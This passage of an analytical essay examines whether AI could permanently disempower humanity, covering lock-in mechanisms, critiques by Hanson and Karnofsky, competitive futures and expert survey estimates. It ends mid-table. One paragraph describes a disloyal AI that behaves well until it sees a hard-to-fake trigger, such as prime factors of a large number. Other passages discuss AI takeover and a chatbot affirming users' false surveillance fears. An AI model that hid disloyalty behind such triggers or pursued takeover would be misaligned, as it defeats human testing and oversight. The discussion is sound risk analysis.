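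Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI use. He thinks opposition to AI could be better organised than those revolts, because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled professionals. Workers whose jobs depended on the AI industry might defend it, and he imagines "AI-loyalists" in open conflict with a resistance movement.

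Opposition could also come from private life. People often resist what seems to restrict their freedom, so they might turn against an AI system that told them how to behave. Others might grow attached to AI companions and campaign on their behalf. Jedlička does not predict which reaction would be stronger, but either could redirect a trend that had looked smooth.

Countries would probably differ as well. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate. Jedlička doubts that AI would spread through all these places in the same way, which is a problem for the claim that disempowerment would be global.

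He also uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that people cause because they *expect* a technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms everything. If enough people believed that AI was about to replace them, they might force governments to stop it, and so prevent what they had expected. Kulveit and his co-authors could welcome this result, since they say that intervention is still possible and presumably wrote their paper partly to encourage it.

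The criticism is fair about emphasis but somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do consider opposition and propose several forms of it, including measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and speeding up democratic processes. They expect most limits on AI to be temporary, because the more valuable a forbidden use is, the more people gain by evading the rule. If only one country adopted strict limits, it might protect its citizens but fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the countries where people had the least influence. The paper does not describe in detail how the conflict would go, and Jedlička is right that the outcome should not be taken for granted.

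Resistance may fail, though. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in the kind of disempowerment he criticises. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so before. A conflict could even speed up disempowerment if governments gave AI more control over their police and armies to win it.

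The history of the Luddites partly supports both sides. They failed to stop the machines, but later generations of industrial workers won higher wages, shorter hours and the vote, in part because factories still needed workers and armies still needed soldiers. Opponents of AI would need to win comparable protections before employers and governments could manage without their labour and military service.

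## How a loss of control could be made to last

People who lost the struggle over AI might still expect their descendants to win a later one, because every past regime has fallen within a tiny fraction of a million years. Hitler promised a Thousand-Year Reich, but it fell after 12 years. The Aztec Empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Given this record, it seems reasonable to expect the next regime to fall too, whether a dictator or a machine runs it.

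MacAskill's Forethought essay compares history to roulette. Nobody can predict where the ball will land while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that a turbulent past is compatible with a settled future. Friction slows a roulette wheel, so anyone who uses the comparison has to explain what would slow history down. *AGI and Lock-in* tries to do this by examining why states have fallen and whether the same causes would still operate after AGI is invented.

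### Why regimes have fallen so far

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four causes, which overlap and are not meant to be a complete list.

*Foreign intervention.* Outsiders can change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Under a world government, there would be no foreign states to intervene. AGI would not create a world government by itself, though it might help one country dominate the rest. The paper claims only that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. World government has not been technologically possible for long, so the fact that none has formed is weak evidence about whether one will.

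Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the paper cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because Sandberg measured how long individuals rule, while Caplan asked what happens to a regime's beliefs after a ruler dies. An AGI would not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

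New technology can upset an established social order. Farming gathered people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would end at technological maturity, when nothing major was left to invent. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a powerless group overtake it.

*Rebellion.* Soldiers and police have sometimes joined revolts or stood aside, but loyal AI systems would do neither. Rebels would then have to defeat the regime by force without inside help, which would be hopeless if the regime were powerful enough.

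Removing most of these causes would extend a regime's life by relatively little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending a regime in any given year. The regime then lasts about 250 years on average. If AGI completely removes three of the causes, the average rises only to 1,000 years. To last a million years, a regime would have to remove all four almost completely without creating a fifth. This may be why Sandberg's figure is so low, since most dictators who escaped old age would soon lose power for another reason.

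### Storing values in minds

An institution that is to pursue the same aims for a million years needs a record of them, and writing is a poor way to keep one. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that modern technology has created, and they did not write down enough for readers to work out what they would have thought.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing values in whole minds, which can answer questions. If whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain into a computer) became possible, an institution's founders could leave copies of themselves. Otherwise, they could train an AGI to understand their aims and discuss difficult cases with it at length. The aims could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons, preserving reverence for a religion, or doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. MacAskill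 compares the result to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means.

This step assumes that people can align an AGI with a goal of their choice, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. However, the institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level systems. A dominant institution, with uncontested military and economic power, could also ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and very expensive to check. And its founders might accept an AGI that shared their values only approximately, because the alternative is to rely on each human generation to pass those values on, which it would do imperfectly.

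The paper predicts that misaligned AI systems will end up in charge if people fail to solve alignment, but it does not discuss whether those systems could build stable institutions. The argument therefore applies most directly to human rulers who have solved alignment. AI systems that seized power could try the same techniques, but they would first have to align their own copies and successors.

### Protecting the copies

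Computers occasionally corrupt data, and over a million years even rare errors would add up. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and that once a year the institution compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the method fails if at least two become corrupted in the same year:

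P(failure) = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, at least three must fail together, which happens about once in 100,000 years.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is corrupted in a year | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99% |
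| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | over 99.9% |

Every two extra copies make failure nearly 30 times rarer, so fifteen unreliable copies would very probably preserve the data for a billion years. Error-correcting codes used in practice give the same protection with much less storage. The institution protects calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer.

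These figures depend on errors being independent. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a single event corrupts every copy, the data will last about 1,000 years on average, however many copies there are. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor hitting the computer. Errors would also not be independent if all the copies shared a software flaw or an attacker knew where they were.

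An institution could survive a local disaster, such as a meteor strike, by storing its data, AI systems and spare equipment at many distant sites and rebuilding any site it lost. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy it. Ord put the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years. Machines should be more likely to survive, partly because they do not catch diseases. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

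### Stopping the values from drifting

Error correction ensures that a computer runs a program correctly, but a program that learns can change even when it runs correctly. AI systems managing a civilisation would have to learn about new circumstances. If their values were mixed up with the rest of their thinking, as human values seem to be, that learning could change their values too.

The proposed solution is to give as little power as possible to systems that have been running for a long time. When the institution faced an important or unfamiliar decision, it would start fresh copies of the original AGI, with no experience that could have changed them, and brief them on the case. It could brief each copy differently, let them discuss the case and take a majority vote. It would often reset the systems that do routine work. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies would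 supervise the system doing it and could veto anything dangerous.

Suppose that founders instruct an AGI to preserve democracy, and that 10,000 years later most citizens are digital minds that can copy themselves. Someone makes a million copies of herself the day before an election, and the institution has to decide whether they can all vote. The institution's fresh copies of the AGI have never considered this question and first have to learn about a very unfamiliar society. The way their advisers describe that society might determine the answer. If the verdict were surprising, it would be hard to say whether the AGI's values had changed or it had applied them sensibly.

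*AGI and Lock-in* offers some tests for drift. The institution should be suspicious if a verdict clearly contradicts what the original AGI said it wanted, if a less informed copy would reject the reasoning after hearing a fair summary of it, or if the verdict depends on the order in which the copies hear the arguments.

Voting works well against random drift, but not against anything that affects all the copies in the same way. If a new argument persuades one copy to abandon the founders' values, it may well persuade them all. Adding copies does not help, because their failures are not independent. A sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social change, so that its old rules never had to cover a new case. Such a regime might be very stable, but it would have given up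 most of what its civilisation could have become, and it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

Testing can also miss disloyalty, because a disloyal system could plan to behave well until it saw something its testers could not produce. For example, it might wait for the two prime factors of a particular enormous number, which nobody can calculate but any computer can check. Supervisors could watch more closely whenever such an input appeared, or use tools that reveal what a system is computing. According to the paper, an institution willing to pay for such transparency could, more likely than not, eventually get a high degree of it.

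### Holding off rivals

The last part of the mechanism is dominance. If loyal AI systems do every essential job, nobody can bring down the institution by going on strike. Its enemies have to take action that the institution can watch for, such as building a weapon or a rival power.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme case in which a separate AGI watches each person all the time. In 2022, computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Watching eight billion people at that price would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be less than 1 per cent of that output. They cite past falls of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take about 12 to 39 years. AGI might also make the world much richer, which would make the surveillance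 easier to afford.

A dominant institution would probably need far less than this. It would mainly have to prevent anyone from acquiring enormously destructive weapons or building a rival in unclaimed parts of space. Citizens could even still change its policies by voting. The paper is most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a highly centralised world may be vulnerable to an attack that could not disable a divided one.

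### How confident are they?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have identified every possible source of change. They are most confident about an institution that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and progress if these threatened its values.

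Lasting for trillions of years is harder. The institution would have to leave Earth, deal with physical events that scientists may not foresee, and possibly meet aliens as powerful as itself. Leaving aliens aside, the paper says that a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and that this possibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

These are judgements about feasibility, not forecasts. Stability might be possible even if hardly anyone would choose to create an institution whose goals they could never change. An estimate of the probability of permanent human disempowerment therefore has to include the chance that someone tries to build such an institution and succeeds. The paper also does not claim that stability would become possible as soon as AGI arrived.

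### Other ways to make power last

MacAskill adds several mechanisms, not all of which need a single AGI enforcing a constitution.

The simplest way to make a loss of control last is immortality. He imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a biological ruler alive. Immortality would give rulers a selfish reason to secure the distant future, since they would expect to live in it. But immortal people can change their minds, and copies of an ambitious man might fight each other for the leadership.

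Rulers could also design their successors and subjects. MacAskill thinks most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and that their makers will choose their preferences. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supports him, and would have little need for surveillance. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give every new mind the opinions that were popular at the time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, designing the next generation could end that progress without anyone intending it.

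People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to have unshakeable faith, or a party member could make his loyalty irrevocable to prove that it was sincere. Social pressure could spread the practice well beyond fanatics. Some choices would be hard to reverse because they include a desire not to reverse them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to. Permanent beliefs would matter most for the long-run future if the people who held them also held power for a very long time.

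Space settlement could preserve a division of power even without a central ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first can keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whichever groups were strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill says the race to settle space could start soon after an explosion in AI capability, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

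Attackers have always found ways to overcome strong defences, including castles and trenches. Defence would have a permanent advantage only if it had the advantage when technology stopped improving, and nobody knows whether it will. If it did, humans who had kept a few star systems could hold them against much stronger machines, but humans who had lost everything could never take anything back.

### Testing "lock-in escape velocity"

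A regime might not need all this technology at the start. Under MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, rulers can use each period of secure power to obtain a longer one. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that their control can also deepen, since a group might at first secure only its own position and fix particular laws or values later. He thinks the American Founding Fathers may already have started such a process. If the United States were the first to build superintelligence, and a world order enforced by AGI adopted liberal ideas from the US constitution, some of the Founders' values might last for an extremely long time.

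The earlier example used terms of 10, 20, 40 years and so on, which add up to more than a million years after 17 terms and more than a billion after 27. The table lowers the risk of falling in the first term to 5 per cent and adds a case in which the risk shrinks slowly.

| Risk of falling in later terms | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts 1 billion years | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 42% | 25% | 0 |
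| Drops by a tenth each term | 65% | 62% | 60% |
| Halves each term | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Even the first row is optimistic. Each term is twice as long as the one before, so a steady 5 per cent risk per term means that the yearly risk halves with each term, from about 1 in 200 in the first to about 1 in 13 million in the seventeenth. That is still not enough for true permanence, because a regime has some chance of never falling only if the risks of all its future terms add up to a finite total. The risk per term therefore has to shrink quickly.

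If the risk halves each term, about half of the total risk comes in the first 10 years and three-quarters in the first 30. Most of the opponents' chances to remove the regime would then come while it was still new, before it had lasted long enough to look permanent.

Several things could stop the risk from falling so fast. Rulers will probably deal with the easiest dangers first and be left with the harder ones. A term of half a million years also includes rare events that hardly ever occur in ten years. Jacob Watts, a reader who replied to MacAskill's post, pointed out that the story seems to keep the rulers' motives constant while their power grows. If those motives changed, the government might survive without preserving its original values. The rulers could try to prevent this by fixing their values early, but a good first decade would not be enough for that, and they would need the whole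 mechanism described in *AGI and Lock-in*.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not die either, but people keep altering it and it gradually stops working well. Immortality alone does not lead to domination, he argues, because immortal beings could go on competing with one another. Of MacAskill's scenarios, Hanson thinks only a very fast takeover by a single AI system, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, comes close to explaining how one set of values could gain control of everything, and he is sceptical of such takeovers.

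Hanson's examples are good evidence that a long life does not guarantee fixed values. They are weaker evidence against *AGI and Lock-in*, which also relies on abilities that cities and firms lack, such as consulting exact copies of their founders and regularly resetting their staff. Hanson's doubts about a fast takeover also matter less if countries could agree to form a dominant institution.

He adds that any power that ruled Earth would probably face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect first contact to be billions of years away. These estimates are a good reason not to say that a loss of control would last "forever", but that is little comfort, because Bostrom's most cautious estimate of humanity's entire future is also a billion years.

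Hanson makes a more serious objection in *Will World Government Rot?*, which is that a world government might decay as it ages. Large software systems become harder to change as their parts grow more interdependent, and people eventually replace them. Legal systems also grow more complicated, although rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Empires rise and fall. Old firms are about as likely to die as young ones, but they grow more slowly. Hanson also cites a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), which found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

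Lock-in escape velocity requires the risk of failure to fall steeply as an institution ages, but in these examples the risk stays level for firms and rises for states. AGI might reverse this pattern, though nobody has yet observed that in any institution.

However, decay may not end an institution that has no competitors. People discard old software because somebody can write a replacement, and a failing empire usually has neighbours or rebels ready to take its land. A dominant institution might prevent any replacement from appearing. It could then become slow, confused and bad at pursuing its own aims while remaining impossible to remove. Hanson asks, without claiming to know, whether a global government would be more like a single firm or organism, which tends to decay, or an open industry or ecosystem, which renews itself as its members compete.

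Hanson had worried that a world government might decay, destroy civilisation or forbid people to settle space. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values. A decaying government would at least be less able to preserve its values. Hanson's review also warns that people who want to prevent lock-in may cause it, because a central power strong enough to limit competition, or to make the world stop and reflect, could use that strength to make its own values permanent.

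### The problem of competition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because it might lead to societies that are stable for billions of years. He then listed lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). He called his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in*, published two years later, partly fills that gap but does not remove the difficulty that concerned him most.

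Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most causes of change within a society. He imagines people whose minds run on computers, living in a virtual world that resets itself whenever someone alters a feature its rulers want to keep. Most modern governments don't want to freeze society, since voters expect them to improve it, but he suspects they might become more willing once there was little left to improve. He also gives a version of the argument, discussed earlier, that a society with enough time will enter a state it never leaves.

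Technology seems less likely to eliminate competition between societies. Even if a government completely controls its own people, another government can still force it to change by attacking or threatening it. Karnofsky suggests several ways this competition might end. The first country to develop very advanced AI might gain such a large lead that it has no serious rivals. The major powers might divide the galaxy among themselves and agree not to invade each other. Space settlements might also be easy to defend.

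All of these are possible, but the ability to copy minds and correct errors does not guarantee any of them. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly assumes that a dominant institution exists and examines whether it could last. Its conclusion can be right even if no such institution ever appears. Whether a loss of control would be permanent therefore depends as much on the politics of the next few decades or centuries as on what computers can preserve.

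### Could values converge?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions that take philosophy seriously could end up behaving very similarly, whatever values they started with. If so, such institutions could not lock in a wide variety of values. Only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could remain different.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives three reasons why people's views might converge, and treats all three as open possibilities. Many political disagreements may be about facts, so better evidence would settle them. There may be objective moral truths that careful thinkers can discover, as physicists discover laws of nature. Even if there are none, people who examined their values carefully enough might still arrive at the same values.

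Convergence would make it less important who won power, but it would not give power back to anyone who had lost it. It would also happen only if the rulers were willing to reflect, and a dictator attached to his present values has a reason to avoid thinking that might change them. Someone who relies on convergence to limit the damage of a takeover therefore has to show both that reflection leads everyone to the same values and that whoever takes over would choose to reflect.

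### Could a world that nobody steers be permanent?

A loss of control may not need a permanent ruler to last. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition drives in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, become farmers or die.

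Bostrom's "whimper" would be a future of this kind, and his essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores similar scenarios. Assadi describes two ways this could become permanent. If technology eventually stopped improving, the most competitive way of life at that point might stay dominant, since no new invention would favour a different one. Alternatively, competition might change what the participants want. Even if they later gained the power to choose their future, they would choose according to values competition had already shaped.

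Much of the modern world seems to contradict this. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which arguably makes them less competitive, yet they survive. Assadi replies that this may be temporary. People today are rich enough to afford some inefficiency, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. If growth and invention slowed, competition would have time to do so. An end to technological change would protect a dictator from upheaval, and it could therefore also make the results of competition permanent.

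Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, very strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence, which would let each group ignore its competitors. If competition would inevitably shape the future without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

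An invented probability of 60 per cent for each gives a result of about 22 per cent. This is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition, but it would need to be lower to allow for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover came first. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but argues that people need to be very confident in at least one of the three safeguards to dismiss the danger.

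Small groups can cooperate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, took turns at the best locations and enforced the rules themselves. Powerful AI systems might be able to cooperate this way worldwide, for example by jointly building machines to enforce a treaty. They would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the design. The winner of a 2015 programming contest with a nuclear disarmament theme wrote inspection software that looked legitimate but could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

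A world government would also have to last. If it controlled competition for a million years and then broke up, that would cover only about a thousandth of the billion years that may remain on Earth. If Hanson is right to doubt that institutions can stay stable, a permanent dictatorship is therefore less likely, but a permanently competitive world is more likely.

The historical objection is also weaker against that kind of world. Farming states have risen and fallen for thousands of years, but when they collapsed, most of their land went to other farmers rather than back to hunter-gatherers. If machines became much more productive than people, the AI-run companies and states that displaced humans might all collapse, and other machines could replace them. The comparison is imperfect, since hunter-gatherers could become farmers, and humans might find a way to join or control the new competitors.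 But besides outlasting any particular regime, humans would need some way to compete with machines or to stop the competition.

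## How likely it is, and what the evidence shows

Judging how likely a permanent loss of control is takes more than arguments about what machines or dictators could do. Researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability, mostly by judgement, but nobody can test their estimates against past cases. Others have measured how existing AI systems behave and how people use them. These measurements are firmer, but they are about much smaller events, most of which people can still undo.

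### Why there is no base rate

Insurers estimate the chance of a flood by counting earlier floods. Humanity has never permanently lost its influence, so there is nothing to count. For events that have never happened, forecasters sometimes use Laplace's law of succession. If something has occurred s times in n trials, the law gives its probability in the next trial as

P = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

One way to estimate the chance of human extinction in the next century is to count the centuries our species has already survived. There have been about 3,000, which gives a chance of about 1 in 3,000. Counting only the 120 or so centuries since farming began gives 0.8 per cent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) mentions this calculation, with an answer of at most about 1 per cent, but adds that if extinction came this century, human activities would almost certainly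 be the cause. Earlier centuries had no advanced AI, so surviving them is hardly evidence about the risk from it. If only centuries with advanced AI count, there are none to count, and the formula gives 50 per cent, which is just its starting assumption.

Forecasters can't build a track record on this question either. If humans lost all influence in 2060, an observer in 2100 could confirm the loss but not that it was permanent.

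### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely cited estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 survey divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The only example given of an extremely bad effect was human extinction, so respondents who expected humans to survive but lose control had to decide for themselves which category that outcome belonged in.

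The later surveys added questions that mention disempowerment. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Each participant saw one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Survey | Cause named in the question | Outcome | Median |
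|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2023 | "Future AI advances" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| 2023 | "Future AI advances", within 100 years | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | "Future AI advances" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

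The 2023 answers are inconsistent as a group. Any catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower question should get an equal or lower probability, but its median answer was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The phrase "inability to control" seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

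AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3 per cent, well above the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51 per cent put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

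The median for the general question doubled in about a year, but the mean is a better guide to the change here. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few of them change their minds. If two respondents in a hundred had answered 5 instead of 10 in 2024, the median across all versions would have dropped below 10. The mean for the general question rose by about two percentage points, from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports for 2023, based on 1,321 answers.

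Forecasts of timing can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but hardly by enough to explain a 56-year gap, and Portfolio reports that the researchers could not fully explain it.

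### Who answers, and about what

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. Grace and her co-authors looked for participation bias in the 2023 survey, but nobody can directly check the opinions of people who never answered. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were over 18 months old when they were published.

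People who choose to attend an event on the subject give far higher figures. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean estimate beforehand was 50.5 per cent, though the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to their version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the survey question. Their answers agree with the researchers', but the models probably learned the answer from published polls, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

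Individuals' estimates are even further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent with that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. It also reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. This lack of exposure might explain some of the low estimates, but it may also be that the people who study those ideas were already worried.

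Several researchers at AI companies gave public estimates in September 2026. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a reported estimate of 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Assuming a constant annual risk, Hubinger's minimum comes to about 1 per cent a year and Williams's figure to about 33 per cent. Williams's condition may account for part of that difference, but its effect can't be determined from these figures alone.

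Most such statements are about extinction, but Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). That is close to permanent disempowerment, though he gave no probability for it in that statement.

People can also give disaster a high probability and still worry more about other things. In the 2024 survey, which asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 online survey of 103 researchers, 30 per cent of whom thought it very plausible that self-improving AI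 would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample was small, and a major risk need not be an existential one.

### Ord's estimate and MacAskill's

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the following hundred years at about 1 in 10, more than half of his total of about 1 in 6 for all causes. He warned that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, which would put the AI risk anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. He also put the chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within the century at about 1 in 2. If all the risk comes from such systems, his estimate implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once they exist.

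That figure covers both extinction and outcomes that people survive. It leaves out dictators who use obedient AI, since their systems would be aligned.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so a fall would mean that events had settled part of what is now undecided.

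A simple example shows why this is not a probability of disaster. Suppose the future will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with an even chance of each. The variance is 2,500, and a fall of a third would leave about 1,667 on average. That fall could come from a 1 in 3 chance that this century completely settles which value the future will have. It could also come from a century that is certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in favor of either outcome. In both cases, the change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse.

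MacAskill also attributes most of the expected fall in variance to causes other than extinction or AI disempowerment, such as a group of humans gaining global power. His view therefore implies that extinction and AI disempowerment together account for less than a sixth of the present variance.

### Why extinction and disempowerment share a number

A 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment could mean 9 per cent for extinction and 1 per cent for disempowerment, or the reverse. Researchers have had little reason to separate the two, because they count both as existential catastrophes and because an AI takeover could lead to either, depending on what the systems did with the people they had defeated. Carlsmith's calculation splits the path to catastrophe into steps but does not separate extinction from disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, irreversible collapse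 and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, but give no probability for any of them.

The word "similarly" in the survey question creates a further difficulty, because it makes the answers depend on moral opinions as well as forecasts. Two people might both expect a comfortable world in which humans have no influence, but one might leave it out of their answer because they think it no great loss, while the other includes it.

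The 2023 survey results hint that some respondents may not see severe disempowerment as a bad outcome. Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the version of the question, gave more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. But only 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, according to the survey paper as quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* pointed out that such answers could be consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. Differences in wording might explain the gap just as well.

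Press reports often leave out the part of the question about disempowerment. For instance, IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) described the 5 per cent as the chance of human extinction.

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about extinction and loss of control separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that humans would become unable to control AI. The higher figure for loss of control makes sense, since people could survive it. But the control question did not specify whether the loss would be permanent.

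Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, so these figures provide almost no evidence about the likelihood of permanent disempowerment.

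### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct measurement of AI weakening people's control over their own lives. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The paper lists Sharma and McCain as Anthropic researchers, so this is a company's research on its own product.

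The team counted a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they held false beliefs about it, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their values. The team could seldom tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. In one pattern, users asked the chatbot what to write to a romantic partner, sent its message word for word and came back for the next one. In another, the chatbot assured people that ordinary coincidences proved they were under surveillance.

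An AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. The main results were:

| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
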